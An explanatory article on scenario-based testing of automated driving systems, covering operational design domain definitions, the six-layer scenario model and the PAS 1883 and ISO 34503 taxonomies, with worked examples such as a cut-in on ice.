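# Scenario layer models and operational design domain taxonomies: can the dimensions of a driving test be listed completely?

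## What a driving scenario is, and why testers list its dimensions

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task for a sustained period: steering, braking, watching the road and reacting to what happens on it. Its makers have to show that it drives safely before it carries people on public roads, and much of their evidence comes from simulation. A simulator varies only what someone has set it up to vary. Engineers therefore list the features that can differ between driving situations, called dimensions, such as lane width, rainfall or the speed of the car ahead. Research projects and standards bodies have turned these lists into published models, classifications and file formats, and simulated tests depend heavily on what they contain.

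### The system and the conditions it is built for

Much of the vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which the engineering association wrote with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It defines six levels of automation, from 0 to 5, and uses the term automated driving system (ADS) for Level 3 and above. At Level 3 the system does all the driving within stated conditions, while a person stays ready to take over on request. At Level 4 the system also handles failures and the end of those conditions by itself, bringing the car to a safe stop if nobody takes over.

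The stated conditions make up the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which engineers designed a driving system to function. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that drives only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Each system has a single ODD, however many variables it takes to describe, and the system works as designed only while all those variables stay within their limits. A car on the right road at the right speed is still outside its ODD if it is in fog that its designers excluded.

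The operational domain (OD) consists of the conditions that actually exist where the vehicle drives. The British standards body BSI (2023) calls the place of deployment the "target operational domain" and notes that this domain may contain conditions outside the ODD. SAE International left the detailed listing of conditions to others. It explained that because possible ODDs vary so widely, its own document describes the division of work between driver and system in more detail than it describes ODDs.

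### Scenes and scenarios

The usual definitions come from *Defining and Substantiating the Terms Scene, Situation, and Scenario for Automated Driving* (2015), in which Ulbrich, Menzel and colleagues reviewed the conflicting usages of the time. They define a scene as a snapshot of the road and its fixed surroundings, everything that moves or could move, and the abilities and viewpoint of each participant. Some earlier authors had let a scene last several seconds, for example as long as an overtaking manoeuvre, but Ulbrich and colleagues objected that it is hard to tell when such a manoeuvre ends and the next scene begins.

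A scenario describes how a situation develops over time through a sequence of scenes. All the possible futures of an initial scene form a tree, and a scenario is one path through it. Testers turn a scenario into a test case by adding criteria for passing and failing.

Ulbrich and colleagues wrote that a description of a scene can be complete only in a simulated world, and that on a real road it is incomplete, uncertain and partly wrong. A simulated scene can be described completely because its world contains only what its programmers put there. They also reserved a place in the scene for measurements that fit no class in the model, including objects of a type that nobody considered at design time, and observed that many implementations ignored such data. A scenario rebuilt from a recorded drive therefore has the same gaps as the recording.

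### Why testers moved from kilometres to scenarios

Makers of driver assistance systems have traditionally proved safety by driving many test kilometres on proving grounds and public roads. In *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) judged this economically unacceptable at higher levels of automation, relying on an earlier analysis by Wachenfeld and Winner. In *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving*, Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2020) put the limit at Level 3, the level at which a human driver stops supervising the system and catching its mistakes.

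Serious crashes are rare. Suppose, in round numbers, that human drivers have one fatal crash in every 200 million km. If crashes happen independently and at a constant rate, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers still has a 5% chance (e⁻³) of covering 600 million km without a fatal crash. A developer would therefore need at least 600 million km without a fatal crash to say with 95% confidence that its system is no more dangerous than human drivers. If the developer then changes the software substantially, the old kilometres may no longer count.

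Scenario-based testing replaces most of this driving. Testers choose the situations that matter, vary them deliberately and skip the long uneventful stretches in between. Menzel and colleagues wanted the derivation of each scenario documented along the way, so that others could trace it.

A scenario contains only what its author put in, whereas a long enough drive on public roads samples whatever those roads contain, including things nobody thought of. Neurohr and colleagues therefore called scenario-based testing a possible enabler of safety approval, whose effectiveness depends on the arguments behind each of its steps. Road driving also remains part of testing. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarizes a UN proposal that would require manufacturers to combine virtual, track and real-world tests.

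### Four degrees of detail

People need scenarios in different forms at different stages of development. Early on, experts looking for hazards discuss scenarios in ordinary language. Engineers who write technical requirements need ranges of physical quantities, and a test rig needs a fixed value for each quantity. Menzel and colleagues found that no single notation could meet all these needs, so they defined functional, logical and concrete scenarios.

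Their worked example begins with a functional scenario, described in words, in which a car follows a truck around a curve in the right lane of a two-lane motorway. The logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and ranges. Each lane is between 2.5 and 3.75 m wide, the curve has a radius between 300 and 900 m, and each vehicle's position along the lane has its own range, but the truck must be ahead of the car. Engineers can attach probability distributions to the ranges. The concrete scenario fixes every value: the lanes are 3 m wide, the curve has a radius of 500 m, and the truck is 20 m ahead of the car.

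Engineers list a scenario's dimensions when they translate its description from words into parameters, and some dimensions get left out at this step. The method has no rule for when to stop adding parameters. Menzel and colleagues said they kept their list short so that the example would fit in the paper, and that a single word such as "truck" calls for many more parameters, such as size, weight and engine power.

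Researchers later added a fourth degree, the abstract scenario, between the functional and the logical. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a statement in a formal logic of time that restricts what may happen, given a model of how the participants behave. Anything the statement doesn't restrict may vary. The table shows one situation, a car cutting in ahead of the test car, in all four forms.

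| Degree | Form | The cut-in |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Ordinary language with an agreed vocabulary | On a motorway, a slower car moves into the test car's lane, close in front of it |
| Abstract | Constraints in a formal logic | At some moment in the next 20 seconds, a slower car enters the test car's lane less than 30 m ahead |
| Logical | Parameters with ranges | Test car at 120 km/h; other car at 80 to 100 km/h; gap of 15 to 25 m |
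| Concrete | One value for each parameter | Test car at 120 km/h; other car at 90 km/h; gap of 20 m |

Even a concrete scenario may not specify the outcome. Neurohr and colleagues distinguish the version before a test, which fixes the starting scene and the settings, from the full course of events afterwards. The test car's own braking determines how events unfold from that starting scene.

They also defined the logical scenario mathematically, as a function *L*: *X* → *C*, where *C* is the set of concrete scenarios and *X* is a parameter space contained in ℝⁿ. Each point of *X* is one choice of parameter values, and *L* maps it to a concrete scenario. The number *n* of listed dimensions is finite by definition.

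Abstract scenarios have no such fixed number, and they can be far more compact. If a driver may either brake or not at each of ten moments, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible courses of events. One short formula can cover them all, while a logical scenario has to represent the choices explicitly in its parameters. A computer can draw thousands of samples from a logical scenario in seconds, but sampling an abstract one requires solving a system of constraints, and for some logics no algorithm can solve every such system. Abstract scenarios also help less with unlisted dimensions than they appear to, because a formula can leave friction unconstrained only if the underlying model of the world includes friction.

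### Lists, languages and what a campaign can vary

Writers on the subject often run together four things that do different work.

A taxonomy is a hierarchy of named classes. The British specification PAS 1883, which Khastgir (2020), in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)*, wrote for BSI, begins with scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. One branch runs from scenery through drivable area to motorways, and from there to motorways with active traffic management. The names in such a hierarchy are its attributes. (The six-layer model from the German PEGASUS project sorts the contents of a scenario in a related way.)

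An ontology adds properties and relations to a taxonomy's classes. If a taxonomy lists "ice" and "road surface", an engineer can use an ontology to record that ice lies on a surface and lowers its friction. Software can use relations like these to reject a scenario with an icy road at 30 °C.

A description language provides the grammar for writing conditions or scenarios in machine-readable form. ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2022), the draft of the international taxonomy ISO 34503, sets separate requirements for the taxonomy and for the format of an ODD definition.

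A scenario parameterization, the space *X* in the notation above, is the set of dimensions and ranges that a particular test campaign can vary. It is usually much smaller than the taxonomy it came from, because every added dimension multiplies the combinations to test. A feature can therefore have a name in the taxonomy and a keyword in the language but still stay constant in every test anyone runs.

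### A cut-in on ice

In the cut-in from the table, the test car is driving at 120 km/h when the other car enters its lane 20 m ahead and holds a steady 90 km/h. The closing speed is 30 km/h, or 8.3 m/s. To avoid contact, the test car has to lose that much speed before the gap closes. Ignoring reaction time, it must decelerate at the square of the closing speed divided by twice the gap, which is 8.3² / (2 × 20), or about 1.7 m/s².

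The maximum deceleration the tyres can provide is roughly the friction coefficient times gravitational acceleration. On a dry road, with a coefficient of about 0.8, this is nearly 8 m/s², and the manoeuvre is easy. On ice, with a coefficient of 0.1, it is about 1 m/s², so the car would need a gap of some 35 m. With only 20 m, it hits the other car at a relative speed of about 20 km/h.

Suppose a team searches for failures across two dimensions, the other car's speed (80 to 100 km/h) and the gap (15 to 25 m), while the simulator holds friction at the dry value. The hardest combination, 80 km/h and 15 m, requires braking at about 4.1 m/s², roughly half of what the dry road allows, so the search correctly finds no failures. On ice, most of the same combinations end in a collision, and the tested car avoids one only when the gap is long and the other car is moving nearly as fast.

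More computing power would not help this team. A million samples, or an algorithm that searches for the most dangerous conditions, would give the same clean result, because no point in the two-dimensional space represents an icy road. Nothing in the output would show that a dimension is missing. The team may even report full coverage, meaning that its tests reached every part of the listed space, although the list lacks completeness, meaning that it does not capture every relevant kind of situation.

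The published lists would have helped here. Khastgir listed the surface of the drivable area as an attribute and noted that weather can affect how a vehicle handles by changing the road surface. An engineer who worked through the taxonomy would have had good reason to add friction as a third dimension, and the search would then have found the collisions almost at once.

### Known and unknown scenarios

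In the icy cut-in, the brakes, sensors and computer can all work as specified and the cars can still collide. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards of this kind, which arise when a system's specification or performance is insufficient. ISO 26262, an older standard, covers faults. A condition outside the vehicle that exposes such an insufficiency, like the ice, is called a triggering condition.

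ISO 21448 divides scenarios into four areas, according to whether developers know of them and whether they are safe. The two unsafe areas matter most. ISO's draft *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021) numbers them Area 2 (known hazardous scenarios) and Area 3 (unknown hazardous scenarios). The software vendor itemis describes the aim of the whole procedure as shrinking both. Engineers can address a known hazard directly by improving the system or restricting its use, and then test again. For unknown hazards, the standard has a separate clause on evaluating the remaining risk.

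"Unknown" covers two different conditions, though. A team may never have tried some combination of values on its list, in which case further searching can uncover the hazard. Or the hazard may depend on a dimension missing from the list, in which case the team could search the listed space forever without finding it. Ice is a mild example of a missing dimension, since any driver from a cold country could have named it. Menzel and colleagues doubted that foresight would always be enough, and wrote in a footnote that, in their opinion, nobody can produce a complete set of requirements for higher levels of automation. If they are right, every test campaign leaves some dimensions out, and the developers and regulators who rely on it need to know what they can conclude from a passed test about the unlisted dimensions.

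## The six-layer model: where it came from and what each layer holds

Engineers are less likely to forget a dimension such as ice if they work from a scheme that has a place for it. One such scheme, the six-layer model, sorts the contents of a driving scenario into six layers, from the road through traffic and weather to digital messages. The model grew out of an earlier method for building virtual city streets and took its six-layer form in PEGASUS, a German research project on how to show that automated driving is safe.

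### From four layers to six

*Effiziente systematische Testgenerierung für Fahrerassistenzsysteme in virtuellen Umgebungen*, a 2013 paper by Schuldt, Saust and colleagues, presented a way to test driver assistance systems in simulated city traffic. Their running example was an assistant that helps drivers through bottlenecks such as roadworks. They built each scenario in four stages. The first was the base road, with curves and lane widths that followed the German guidelines for city streets. The second adapted the road to the situation under test, for instance with barriers and yellow temporary markings. The original markings stayed underneath so that testers could test a system on contradictory lines. The third stage added traffic, and the fourth added daylight, weather and regional differences such as road markings in another colour.

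A tester could stop after two stages and have a static scene, or change the weather and keep everything else. City traffic allows infinitely many combinations in theory, so Schuldt and colleagues proposed choosing tests so that every pair of values from two different parameters appears together at least once. They reasoned that many faults come from a combination of just two parameters.

Schuldt developed the four layers further in a 2017 doctoral thesis, and the PEGASUS researchers adapted them to motorways. Their example system, which Form (2018) described in a project presentation, was a Level 3 "highway chauffeur" that follows traffic and changes lanes at up to 130 km/h.

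The fifth layer came from an attempt to generate motorway scenes automatically. In an earlier project, the same research group had combined entries from a database and got many scenes that were physically impossible or made no sense. *Ontology based Scene Creation for the Development of Automated Vehicles* (Bagschik, Menzel and Maurer, 2017) therefore describes how German motorways work, using an ontology with 284 classes, 762 logical axioms and 75 further rules. Traffic rules depend on each other and on the road. Separate speed limits for each lane, for example, require at least three lanes in each direction. To keep track of such dependencies, the paper puts traffic rules and the signs that express them in a separate layer, above the shape of the road. It also separates temporary changes from permanent equipment. For a three-lane motorway in good weather, with three vehicles and three possible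 positions in each lane, the program produced 1,016 different scenes.

In 2018 Bock and colleagues added a sixth layer for digital maps and V2X messages, which vehicles exchange by radio with each other and with roadside equipment. PEGASUS ended with a model for motorways, while its successors, SET Level and VV-Methods, which both began in 2019, dealt with cities (Köster, 2024).

Scholtes, Westhofen and colleagues (2020) revised the model for this purpose in *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic*. They complained that earlier authors had moved items between layers and renamed them until the versions conflicted. Even within one paper, Bagschik and colleagues assigned road markings to layer 1 in their definition but listed the painted lines under layer 2 in their example. The table compares Schuldt's thesis, the five-layer motorway version and the urban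 revision.

| Item | Four layers (2017) | Five layers (2017) | Urban six layers (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the road | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Road markings | 1 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| Traffic signs | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Guardrails | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Buildings | 2 | 4, with other objects | 2 |
| Roadworks | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Traffic | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Weather | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Digital messages | none | none | 6 |

Most of the changes in the last column arose because city streets have many more objects beside them than motorways do. Scholtes and colleagues reserved layer 2 for these roadside objects and moved the signs into layer 1 with the road, so layer 1 now describes where and how people may drive.

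### Expert sorting

At each step, engineers chose the categories from what they already knew. Schuldt and colleagues told testers to look for influencing factors in the system's specification and existing scenario catalogues. Bagschik and colleagues used road-building guidelines, the functional description of the system and expert knowledge. For the urban version, Scholtes and colleagues drew on earlier papers, traffic law and the official catalogue of German road signs. They argued for their categories with definitions and examples, but did not measure, for example, how many crashes involve a factor that no layer contains.

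This approach has an advantage over inferring categories from recorded drives, because experts can include things that no recording has captured. For example, a guideline for roadworks covers permitted layouts that a test car might not meet in years of driving. But guidelines describe roads as they should be, and Bagschik and colleagues acknowledged that some real roads do not follow them and that only real-world data can reveal these cases. They therefore recommended using their generator alongside recorded data.

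### The contents of the layers

Scholtes and colleagues compare the model to a board game. Layers 1 to 3 are the board, layer 4 contains the pieces, and layers 5 and 6 hang above the board and influence everything on it.

Layer 1 is the road network and everything permanent that guides traffic. It includes the road's course, slope, junctions, markings, signs and traffic lights. It also includes the surface material, such as asphalt or cobblestones, and features such as potholes, manhole covers and speed bumps. Users of the model don't have to describe what a sign means, because the authors take the meanings from German traffic law and the Vienna Convention on Road Signs and Signals, an international treaty.

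Layer 2 contains fixed objects that normally stand beside the road, such as buildings, trees, fences, street lamps, bus shelters and guardrails. It also includes tunnels and bridges. Objects that direct traffic belong to layer 1, so an official sign to a tourist sight is in layer 1, while an advertising board is in layer 2.

Layer 3 covers temporary changes to the first two layers, such as roadwork signs, traffic cones, provisional markings, a fallen tree or sand on the road. In principle, it contains only new examples or altered states of the kinds of object in layers 1 and 2. Traffic cones fit this rule because the German catalogue classes them as signs, but boulders fit it less well. Scholtes and colleagues also put boulders in layer 3, although they mention none in the layers below.

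Scholtes and colleagues had trouble deciding how long "temporary" lasts. Bagschik and colleagues had set the limit at one day without giving a reason, which is too short for most building sites. German regulations have no common limit. The roadworks guidelines distinguish jobs that take less than a day from longer ones, a handbook on road markings has a category for temporary markings that stay more than 180 days, and a temporary building needs a special permit after three months in one place. Scholtes and colleagues suggested three months as a guide for roadside structures but otherwise left the decision to the user, case by case, so two careful teams could put the same long-running building site in different layers.

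Layer 4 contains whatever moves or could move. It includes cars, trams, cyclists, pedestrians and animals, even when a car is parked or a person is standing still. It also includes household rubbish bins, a ball rolling towards the street and a drinks can that a child kicks. At a building site, the barriers and signs are in layer 3 and the excavator is in layer 4.

Layer 5 covers environmental conditions: rain, fog, wind, cloud, the position of the sun, and artificial light from lamps or illuminated advertisements. It also includes whether the road is dry, wet or icy.

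Layer 6 contains digital information, including V2X messages, mobile network strength, and the current state of traffic lights and switchable signs. If a car receives a warning about a traffic jam that does not exist, the tester records the empty road in layer 4 and the false warning in layer 6. Bock and colleagues had included digital maps in this layer, but Scholtes and colleagues do not mention them in their description of it.

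### Rules for assigning items

Scholtes and colleagues added eight guidelines for doubtful cases. The most important separates space from time, so that layers 1 to 3 hold only things that stay the same while a scenario runs, and anything that changes goes into layers 4 to 6. A team that films the same junction on ten days can then describe the road and buildings once and reuse the description. The split also matches two file formats that simulators read, OpenDRIVE for the road network and OpenSCENARIO for what happens on it.

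An object can have properties in several layers, but each property should belong to only one layer. If a property seems to fit two layers, the user picks the one where it has the most influence. In the urban version, layers can influence each other in any direction, whereas in Schuldt's thesis influence ran only from higher layers to lower ones. Heavy traffic (layer 4), for instance, may lead to cars driving on the hard shoulder. This changes the use of the road (layer 1), and the user records the change in layer 3.

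The model also describes only what an outside observer could physically detect, independent of any road user's point of view. It therefore leaves out goals, values and expected behaviour, and Scholtes and colleagues distanced themselves from the word "interactions", which earlier versions had used for layer 4. A driver's plan to turn left appears in the description only through outward signs such as an indicator light or a radio message. A tester who wants to vary road users' intentions has to get that dimension from another source.

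When information is useful but too laborious to describe in full, users may attach an annotation to an object. For example, they can note that a bush is swaying in the wind without giving every leaf a trajectory in layer 4.

### Trees, snow, traffic lights and police officers

The layer a tree belongs to depends on when the scenario begins. A tree standing beside the road is in layer 2. If it falls, it has a trajectory and belongs to layer 4. Once it lies across the road, it is a temporary modification and belongs to layer 3. If the scenario starts before the fall and continues afterwards, however, the fallen tree cannot be in layer 3, because everything in that layer has to stay constant throughout the scenario.

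Snow on a road marking raises the same issue. If the snow hides the marking throughout the scenario, the marking's visibility belongs in layer 3. If falling snow gradually covers the marking, its visibility belongs in layer 4. The snowfall itself is in layer 5 in both cases. Scholtes and colleagues admit that putting one property in two layers goes against their own guideline, but they defend the exception because it follows from the definitions. They treat a marking covered by lost cargo the same way, since the cause makes no difference. Under this rule, the classification can change with the length of the recording. If a ten-minute recording of snowfall is cut into clips of a few seconds, a marking that fades over the full ten minutes may look constant in each clip.

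A traffic light's post and lamps are in layer 1 and its current colour is in layer 6, even if the light has no radio link and runs on a simple timer. Scholtes and colleagues considered putting the colour in layer 5, since a change from red to green slightly alters the light in the street, but judged its influence on traffic to be far greater. This is sensible but hard to reconcile with their principle that users should not anticipate what an object does in a scenario, because ranking the influence of a red light seems to require knowing what it is for. By contrast, the light from a street lamp is in layer 5, while the lamp itself is in layer 2.

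A police officer directing traffic is a pedestrian in layer 4. A user may add an annotation that the officer is on duty, or that an ambulance has its siren on. Such annotations can be essential for an automated car, because in many countries an officer's signals override the traffic lights, though Scholtes and colleagues describe them as interesting but not necessarily essential. A test campaign that varies the number, position and speed of pedestrians could include thousands of them but no officer directing traffic.

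The urban model leaves out the friction coefficient, which decided the outcome of the cut-in on ice. Bagschik and colleagues had treated it as a property of the lane in layer 1, affected by rain in the weather layer. Scholtes and colleagues removed it because grip depends on the tyre as well as the road, so the same stretch of ice has a different coefficient for each vehicle. They expect users to work out the value from properties in the description. They also leave out sight lines. The model contains the positions of the parked van and the child, so a user can calculate whether the van hides the child from a given car.

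This is logically tidy but leaves a gap in practice. A team going through the layers will find "icy" in layer 5 and can add it to the test plan, but somebody still has to turn the word into a friction coefficient for the car's tyres and pass it to the simulator. If nobody does, the simulator will run the icy cut-in with dry-road grip and the car will stop in time.

### One intersection, seen from above

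To show that the model works in practice, Scholtes and colleagues applied it to a drone video of a four-armed junction in a German city. In layer 1 they put the road, its surface and its markings, including stop lines and a crosswalk, though the traffic signs were hardly visible from the air. Layer 2 held street lamps, buildings, plants, bicycle stands and a fountain. Layer 3 was empty because there were no roadworks or other temporary changes. Layer 4 included four cars on the street, parked vehicles, bicycles and a group of four pedestrians on the crosswalk.

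The last two layers were harder to describe. The authors could tell from the video that the road was dry, that there was no precipitation and that objects cast shadows, but they wrote that a complete description of layer 5 would need additional data. They left layer 6 empty because the junction had no traffic lights or V2X equipment and, as far as they knew, none of the vehicles had V2X equipment. They would have had to measure the strength of the mobile network separately.

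This is thin evidence, because it comes from one recording of a fairly ordinary junction, sorted by the people who wrote the rules. Having a second team sort the same video and comparing the results would have been the natural way to test whether the guidelines remove the ambiguities, but they did not do this. The example does show that recordings provide more data for some layers than for others. A team that builds its scenarios from drone videos will have good data on where everyone was but much poorer data on light, wind and messages, so it will find positions easier to vary.

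### Having a place for an item and having it on the list

A layer model can be called complete because every item has one definite place in it, or because it already lists every relevant item. Scholtes and colleagues worked mainly on the first kind of completeness. They wanted it to be clear which layer a traffic cone or a tram belongs to, and apart from the awkward cases above they largely succeeded. They said that their table of the layers' contents gave only examples and was incomplete. A more detailed inventory was to follow in an ontology.

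A scheme can have a layer for every object in a scene and still lack a dimension needed to describe that scene. The motorway generator described by Bagschik and colleagues had a layer for vehicles, which covered both trucks and motorcycles. Yet it could not produce two motorcycles riding one behind the other alongside a single long truck, because the program assigned vehicles to positions in a lane without considering their size. The missing dimension was length, and checking whether the layers were well defined would not have revealed the omission.

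Machine perception is a larger gap, and Scholtes and colleagues left it to future work. They wrote that a system that plans a route often needs to know only what the road surface is made of. For a camera or a laser scanner, the materials of everything else matter too, as do reflections and dirt. A glass façade fits easily into layer 2 as part of a building, but whether it reflects an oncoming car into the camera depends on the glass, the sun and the camera's position. Including the camera's position conflicts with the rule against describing the world from one road user's position. Dirt on a sensor fits the model even less well, because it is on the test vehicle and not in its surroundings. It is still a practical problem, and Scholtes and colleagues cite a news report about a wiper that Google fitted to its laser scanner to clear off rain and bird droppings. They thought that perception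 might require changes or additions to the model, or that the planned ontology could deal with it, but they did not propose a seventh layer.

So the model covers most of what a bystander could see at a junction but leaves out some things that affect how a car perceives the junction. Sorting examples into layers cannot establish the stronger assumption that six layers could in principle describe everything relevant.

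### Later versions

Other groups have since drawn on the model. ASAM, the industry association that publishes OpenSCENARIO, lists both the urban revision and the PEGASUS method among the references for its scenario language.

The layers are also useful for instructing generative models. In *Driving scenario generation and evaluation using a structured layer representation* (2025), Hubert, Elghazaly and Frank used them to invent rare driving situations. They took ten twenty-second scenes from a public collection of driving videos and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model describe each one layer by layer. They then asked a language model to make each scene unusual by rewriting only one layer, so most of each invented scenario stayed close to a real street.

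They dropped layer 6 because they wanted to turn the descriptions into video, and digital information is not visible. But in the urban model, layer 6 also contains the colour of the traffic lights, so anyone who removes it has to record the colour in another layer or lose it.

Hubert and colleagues also gave each layer a fixed set of object types so that they could compare scenes numerically. For layer 4, their example has six types: vehicle, cyclist, pedestrian, animal, inanimate object and other. A scene with two vehicles, one pedestrian and one inanimate object becomes the list of counts (2, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0). To compare two scenes, they treat the lists as vectors *a* and *b* and calculate the cosine of the angle between them, *a*·*b* / (|*a*| |*b*|). The result is 1 when the scenes have object types in the same proportions and 0 when they have no object types in common. They consider a synthetic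 scene more original the less it resembles the most similar real scene.

Such a score depends only on the proportions of each type. Doubling every count leaves the direction of the vector unchanged, so a scene with four vehicles, two pedestrians and two inanimate objects scores as identical to the one above. Replacing a dog with an elephant does not change the score either, because both are animals. The researchers' second measure compares the wording of the descriptions and should detect that difference. In the count, unforeseen objects all go under "other", however little they have in common.

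## Taxonomies of the operational design domain: BSI PAS 1883 and ISO 34503

Besides describing scenarios, a developer has to state the conditions under which its system may drive, in terms that a regulator, an insurer or a city council can check. BSI published a common vocabulary for such statements, PAS 1883, in August 2020, with sponsorship from the British government's Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles. BSI produces a PAS, or publicly available specification, quickly to meet an immediate need, and it does not have the status of a British Standard. Khastgir, of the University of Warwick, was the technical author. The steering group included the insurer AXA XL, the Met Office, the mapping agency Ordnance Survey and the driving-software companies Five AI and Wayve.

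### Down the tree

The taxonomy has three main branches. Scenery is everything that stays in place. Environmental conditions are weather, airborne particles, light and radio links. Dynamic elements are everything that moves, including the automated vehicle.

Scenery is the largest category and has six branches. Zones are areas with their own rules or conditions, such as a school zone or a street where tall buildings block satellite signals. Four more branches cover junctions, special structures (tunnels, toll plazas, rail crossings), fixed structures (buildings, street lights, vegetation) and temporary structures (roadworks, detours). The sixth, drivable area, covers roads and any other surface a vehicle may use, such as the footpaths where some slow shuttles run. It divides into type, geometry, lanes, signs, edge and surface. Surface includes three classes of material, four kinds of damage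 and seven conditions: ice, flooding, mirage, snow, standing water, wetness and contamination by things like leaves or oil.

The text gives the number of drivable area types as five but lists seven: motorways, radial roads (A-roads), distributor roads (B-roads), minor roads, slip roads, parking and shared space. The first five are roads, so perhaps somebody added the last two later without updating the number.

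Several environmental conditions come with numbers.

| Attribute | Classes in PAS 1883:2020 |
|---|---|
| Rain | Light, below 2.5 mm/h; moderate, 2.5 to 7.6; heavy, 7.6 to 50; violent, 50 to 100; cloudburst, above 100 |
| Wind | Thirteen classes, from calm (0 to 0.2 m/s) to hurricane force (32.7 m/s and above) |
| Snowfall | Light, visibility above 1 km; moderate, 0.5 to 1 km; heavy, below 0.5 km |
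| Light | Day, above 2,000 lux; low ambient light, 1 to 2,000 lux; night, below 1 lux |

Users may change the suggested class boundaries for rain and wind, but the units are compulsory. For rain, users must also give the period and area over which they measured it, because rain can change within seconds and over tens of metres. A weather radar may give a figure of 5 mm/h when the rain at the car is briefly much heavier.

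Dynamic elements take up less than a page. The attributes for traffic are density, volume, flow rate, the type of road user and the presence of special vehicles such as ambulances. The only compulsory attribute for the automated vehicle is its speed.

### Thirteen winds and one word for animals

The level of detail varies widely. Wind has thirteen classes, volcanic ash has one, and roundabouts come in five kinds, each with or without traffic lights. Animals are covered by a single word in a sentence about types of road user. Temperature, hail and freezing rain appear only in a note, together with humidity, air pressure and solar flares, as things users may take into account.

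Khastgir took the wind classes from the World Meteorological Organization's version of the Beaufort scale and referred readers to the national road design manual for roundabouts. The specification seems to be most detailed where another profession already had a scale to borrow. Borrowing is a reasonable way to write a specification quickly, but it makes the number of classes under an attribute a poor guide to how much that attribute affects a car.

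This imbalance affects anyone who measures coverage by counting classes. Suppose a team reports the share of listed classes that appear in at least one of its tests. Thirteen runs in thirteen different wind classes add thirteen classes to the count. A run with a deer on the road adds one, and another with a loose dog adds none, because both animals fall in the same class. A note in the specification gives all attributes equal importance, but this doesn't correct the imbalance, which comes from how finely each attribute is divided.

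### What users may add and what a broad class includes

The scope describes PAS 1883 as a minimum taxonomy. Users may add attributes where the listed ones don't represent their operating environment, provided the additions don't conflict with the listed ones. A developer concerned about hail can therefore add it, but one who has never considered hail can still conform without it.

Khastgir also let each party choose how detailed its definition should be, since a council buying a shuttle service may write a page while the manufacturer writes a long technical definition. But whoever declares a broad class must comply with all its subclasses, including those not named in the definition, so that a vague definition cannot hide a restriction. For example, a developer who declares "roundabouts" has committed to all ten kinds, from the large signalized one to the mini-roundabout without lights.

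However, it works only as far down as the tree goes. "Animals" has no subclasses, so a developer who declares it makes a commitment of unclear scope. It might cover only dogs and deer, or also a swan that stays on the carriageway.

### A motorway system as a checklist and as text

An annex to the specification gives one example ODD both as a checklist and as text. The system drives on motorways, A-roads and B-roads but not on minor roads. It needs a divided road with at least two lanes, each at least 3.7 m wide, and traffic that keeps to the left. It drives on asphalt and concrete but not on cobblestones, gravel or granite setts. The checklist has a row for each of these attributes, with a "yes", a "no" or a limit. The text version covers the same attributes in stock sentences built around "we allow" or "we do not allow".

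The last statement in the text, that the system may not use motorways in rainfall, has no equivalent in the checklist. Each row of a checklist permits or excludes one attribute regardless of the others. If *R* is the set of permitted road types and *W* the set of permitted weather conditions, the checklist permits every pair in *R* × *W*. The designers want to permit only three of the four combinations below.

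| | Dry | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | Allowed | Not allowed |
| A-road | Allowed | Allowed |

No choice of ticks produces this pattern. Ticking both road types and both kinds of weather allows wet motorways. Removing the tick for motorways also rules out dry motorways, and removing the tick for rain also rules out wet A-roads. The team could add a row called "motorways in rain", but twenty attributes form 190 pairs, and some restrictions involve three attributes at once. In practice, somebody would probably solve the problem with text, by writing "yes, except in rain" in the motorway cell. The example's cells already contain remarks such as "minimum of two lanes".

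Text descriptions have weaknesses too. The checklist has no rows for weather, and the text mentions rain only in the exception, so a reader has to infer that wet A-roads are allowed. If everything unmentioned is allowed, the system may also drive in fog, snow and darkness, but if everything unmentioned is excluded, it may not drive in any weather. Machine-readable formats such as ASAM OpenODD have to specify which default applies. The text also limits the "radius of curvature" to less than 1/500 m, which is 2 mm. Presumably the intended limit is a curvature of at most 1/500 per metre, that is, a radius of at least 500 m.

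A second example comes from Capri, a project that ran an off-road trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. This time the text lacks a detail that the checklist includes. It accepts snow and standing water without a limit, while the checklist accepts them in "small depths only". The text does set maximum values of 10 mm/h for rain and 15 m/s for wind. Both values fall in the middle of a suggested class, so the project could not have stated its limits with the class names alone.

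### From British specification to international standard

The draft that ISO's members voted on between July and September 2022, ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2022), had "taxonomy" in its title. The standard published in August 2023, ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), was titled a "specification", which fits better because the document also sets rules for the format of an ODD definition. BSI had left the format out of PAS 1883.

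ISO 34503 repeats much of the text of PAS 1883. Khastgir had illustrated dependence between attributes with a system limited to 70 mph in dry weather and 40 mph in rain. ISO 34503 uses the same example with limits of 70 km/h and 40 km/h.

BSI withdrew the Khastgir edition on 25 March 2025. Its replacement, BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025), is numbered PAS 1883:2025 but is guidance on applying the ISO standard. BSI removed the content that ISO had superseded and expanded on the grammar for ODD statements. It also extended the thin branch on dynamic elements with attributes for types of motor vehicle and for vulnerable road users such as pedestrians and cyclists. According to the consultation draft, BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, the new edition would also include detailed examples of how to describe wind and rain over space and time.

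Some of ISO's changes to the taxonomy fill gaps. ISO 34503 gives air temperature its own clause, as it does wind, rain and snow, but hail and freezing rain still have none. It adds primary roads, making eight types of drivable area. Lane markings may be clear, blurred, temporary or absent, and a bank of snow can form the edge of the road. Users may also classify signs by language. PAS 1883 divided only motorways by whether they had active traffic management, and ISO 34503 extends that distinction to every type of drivable area.

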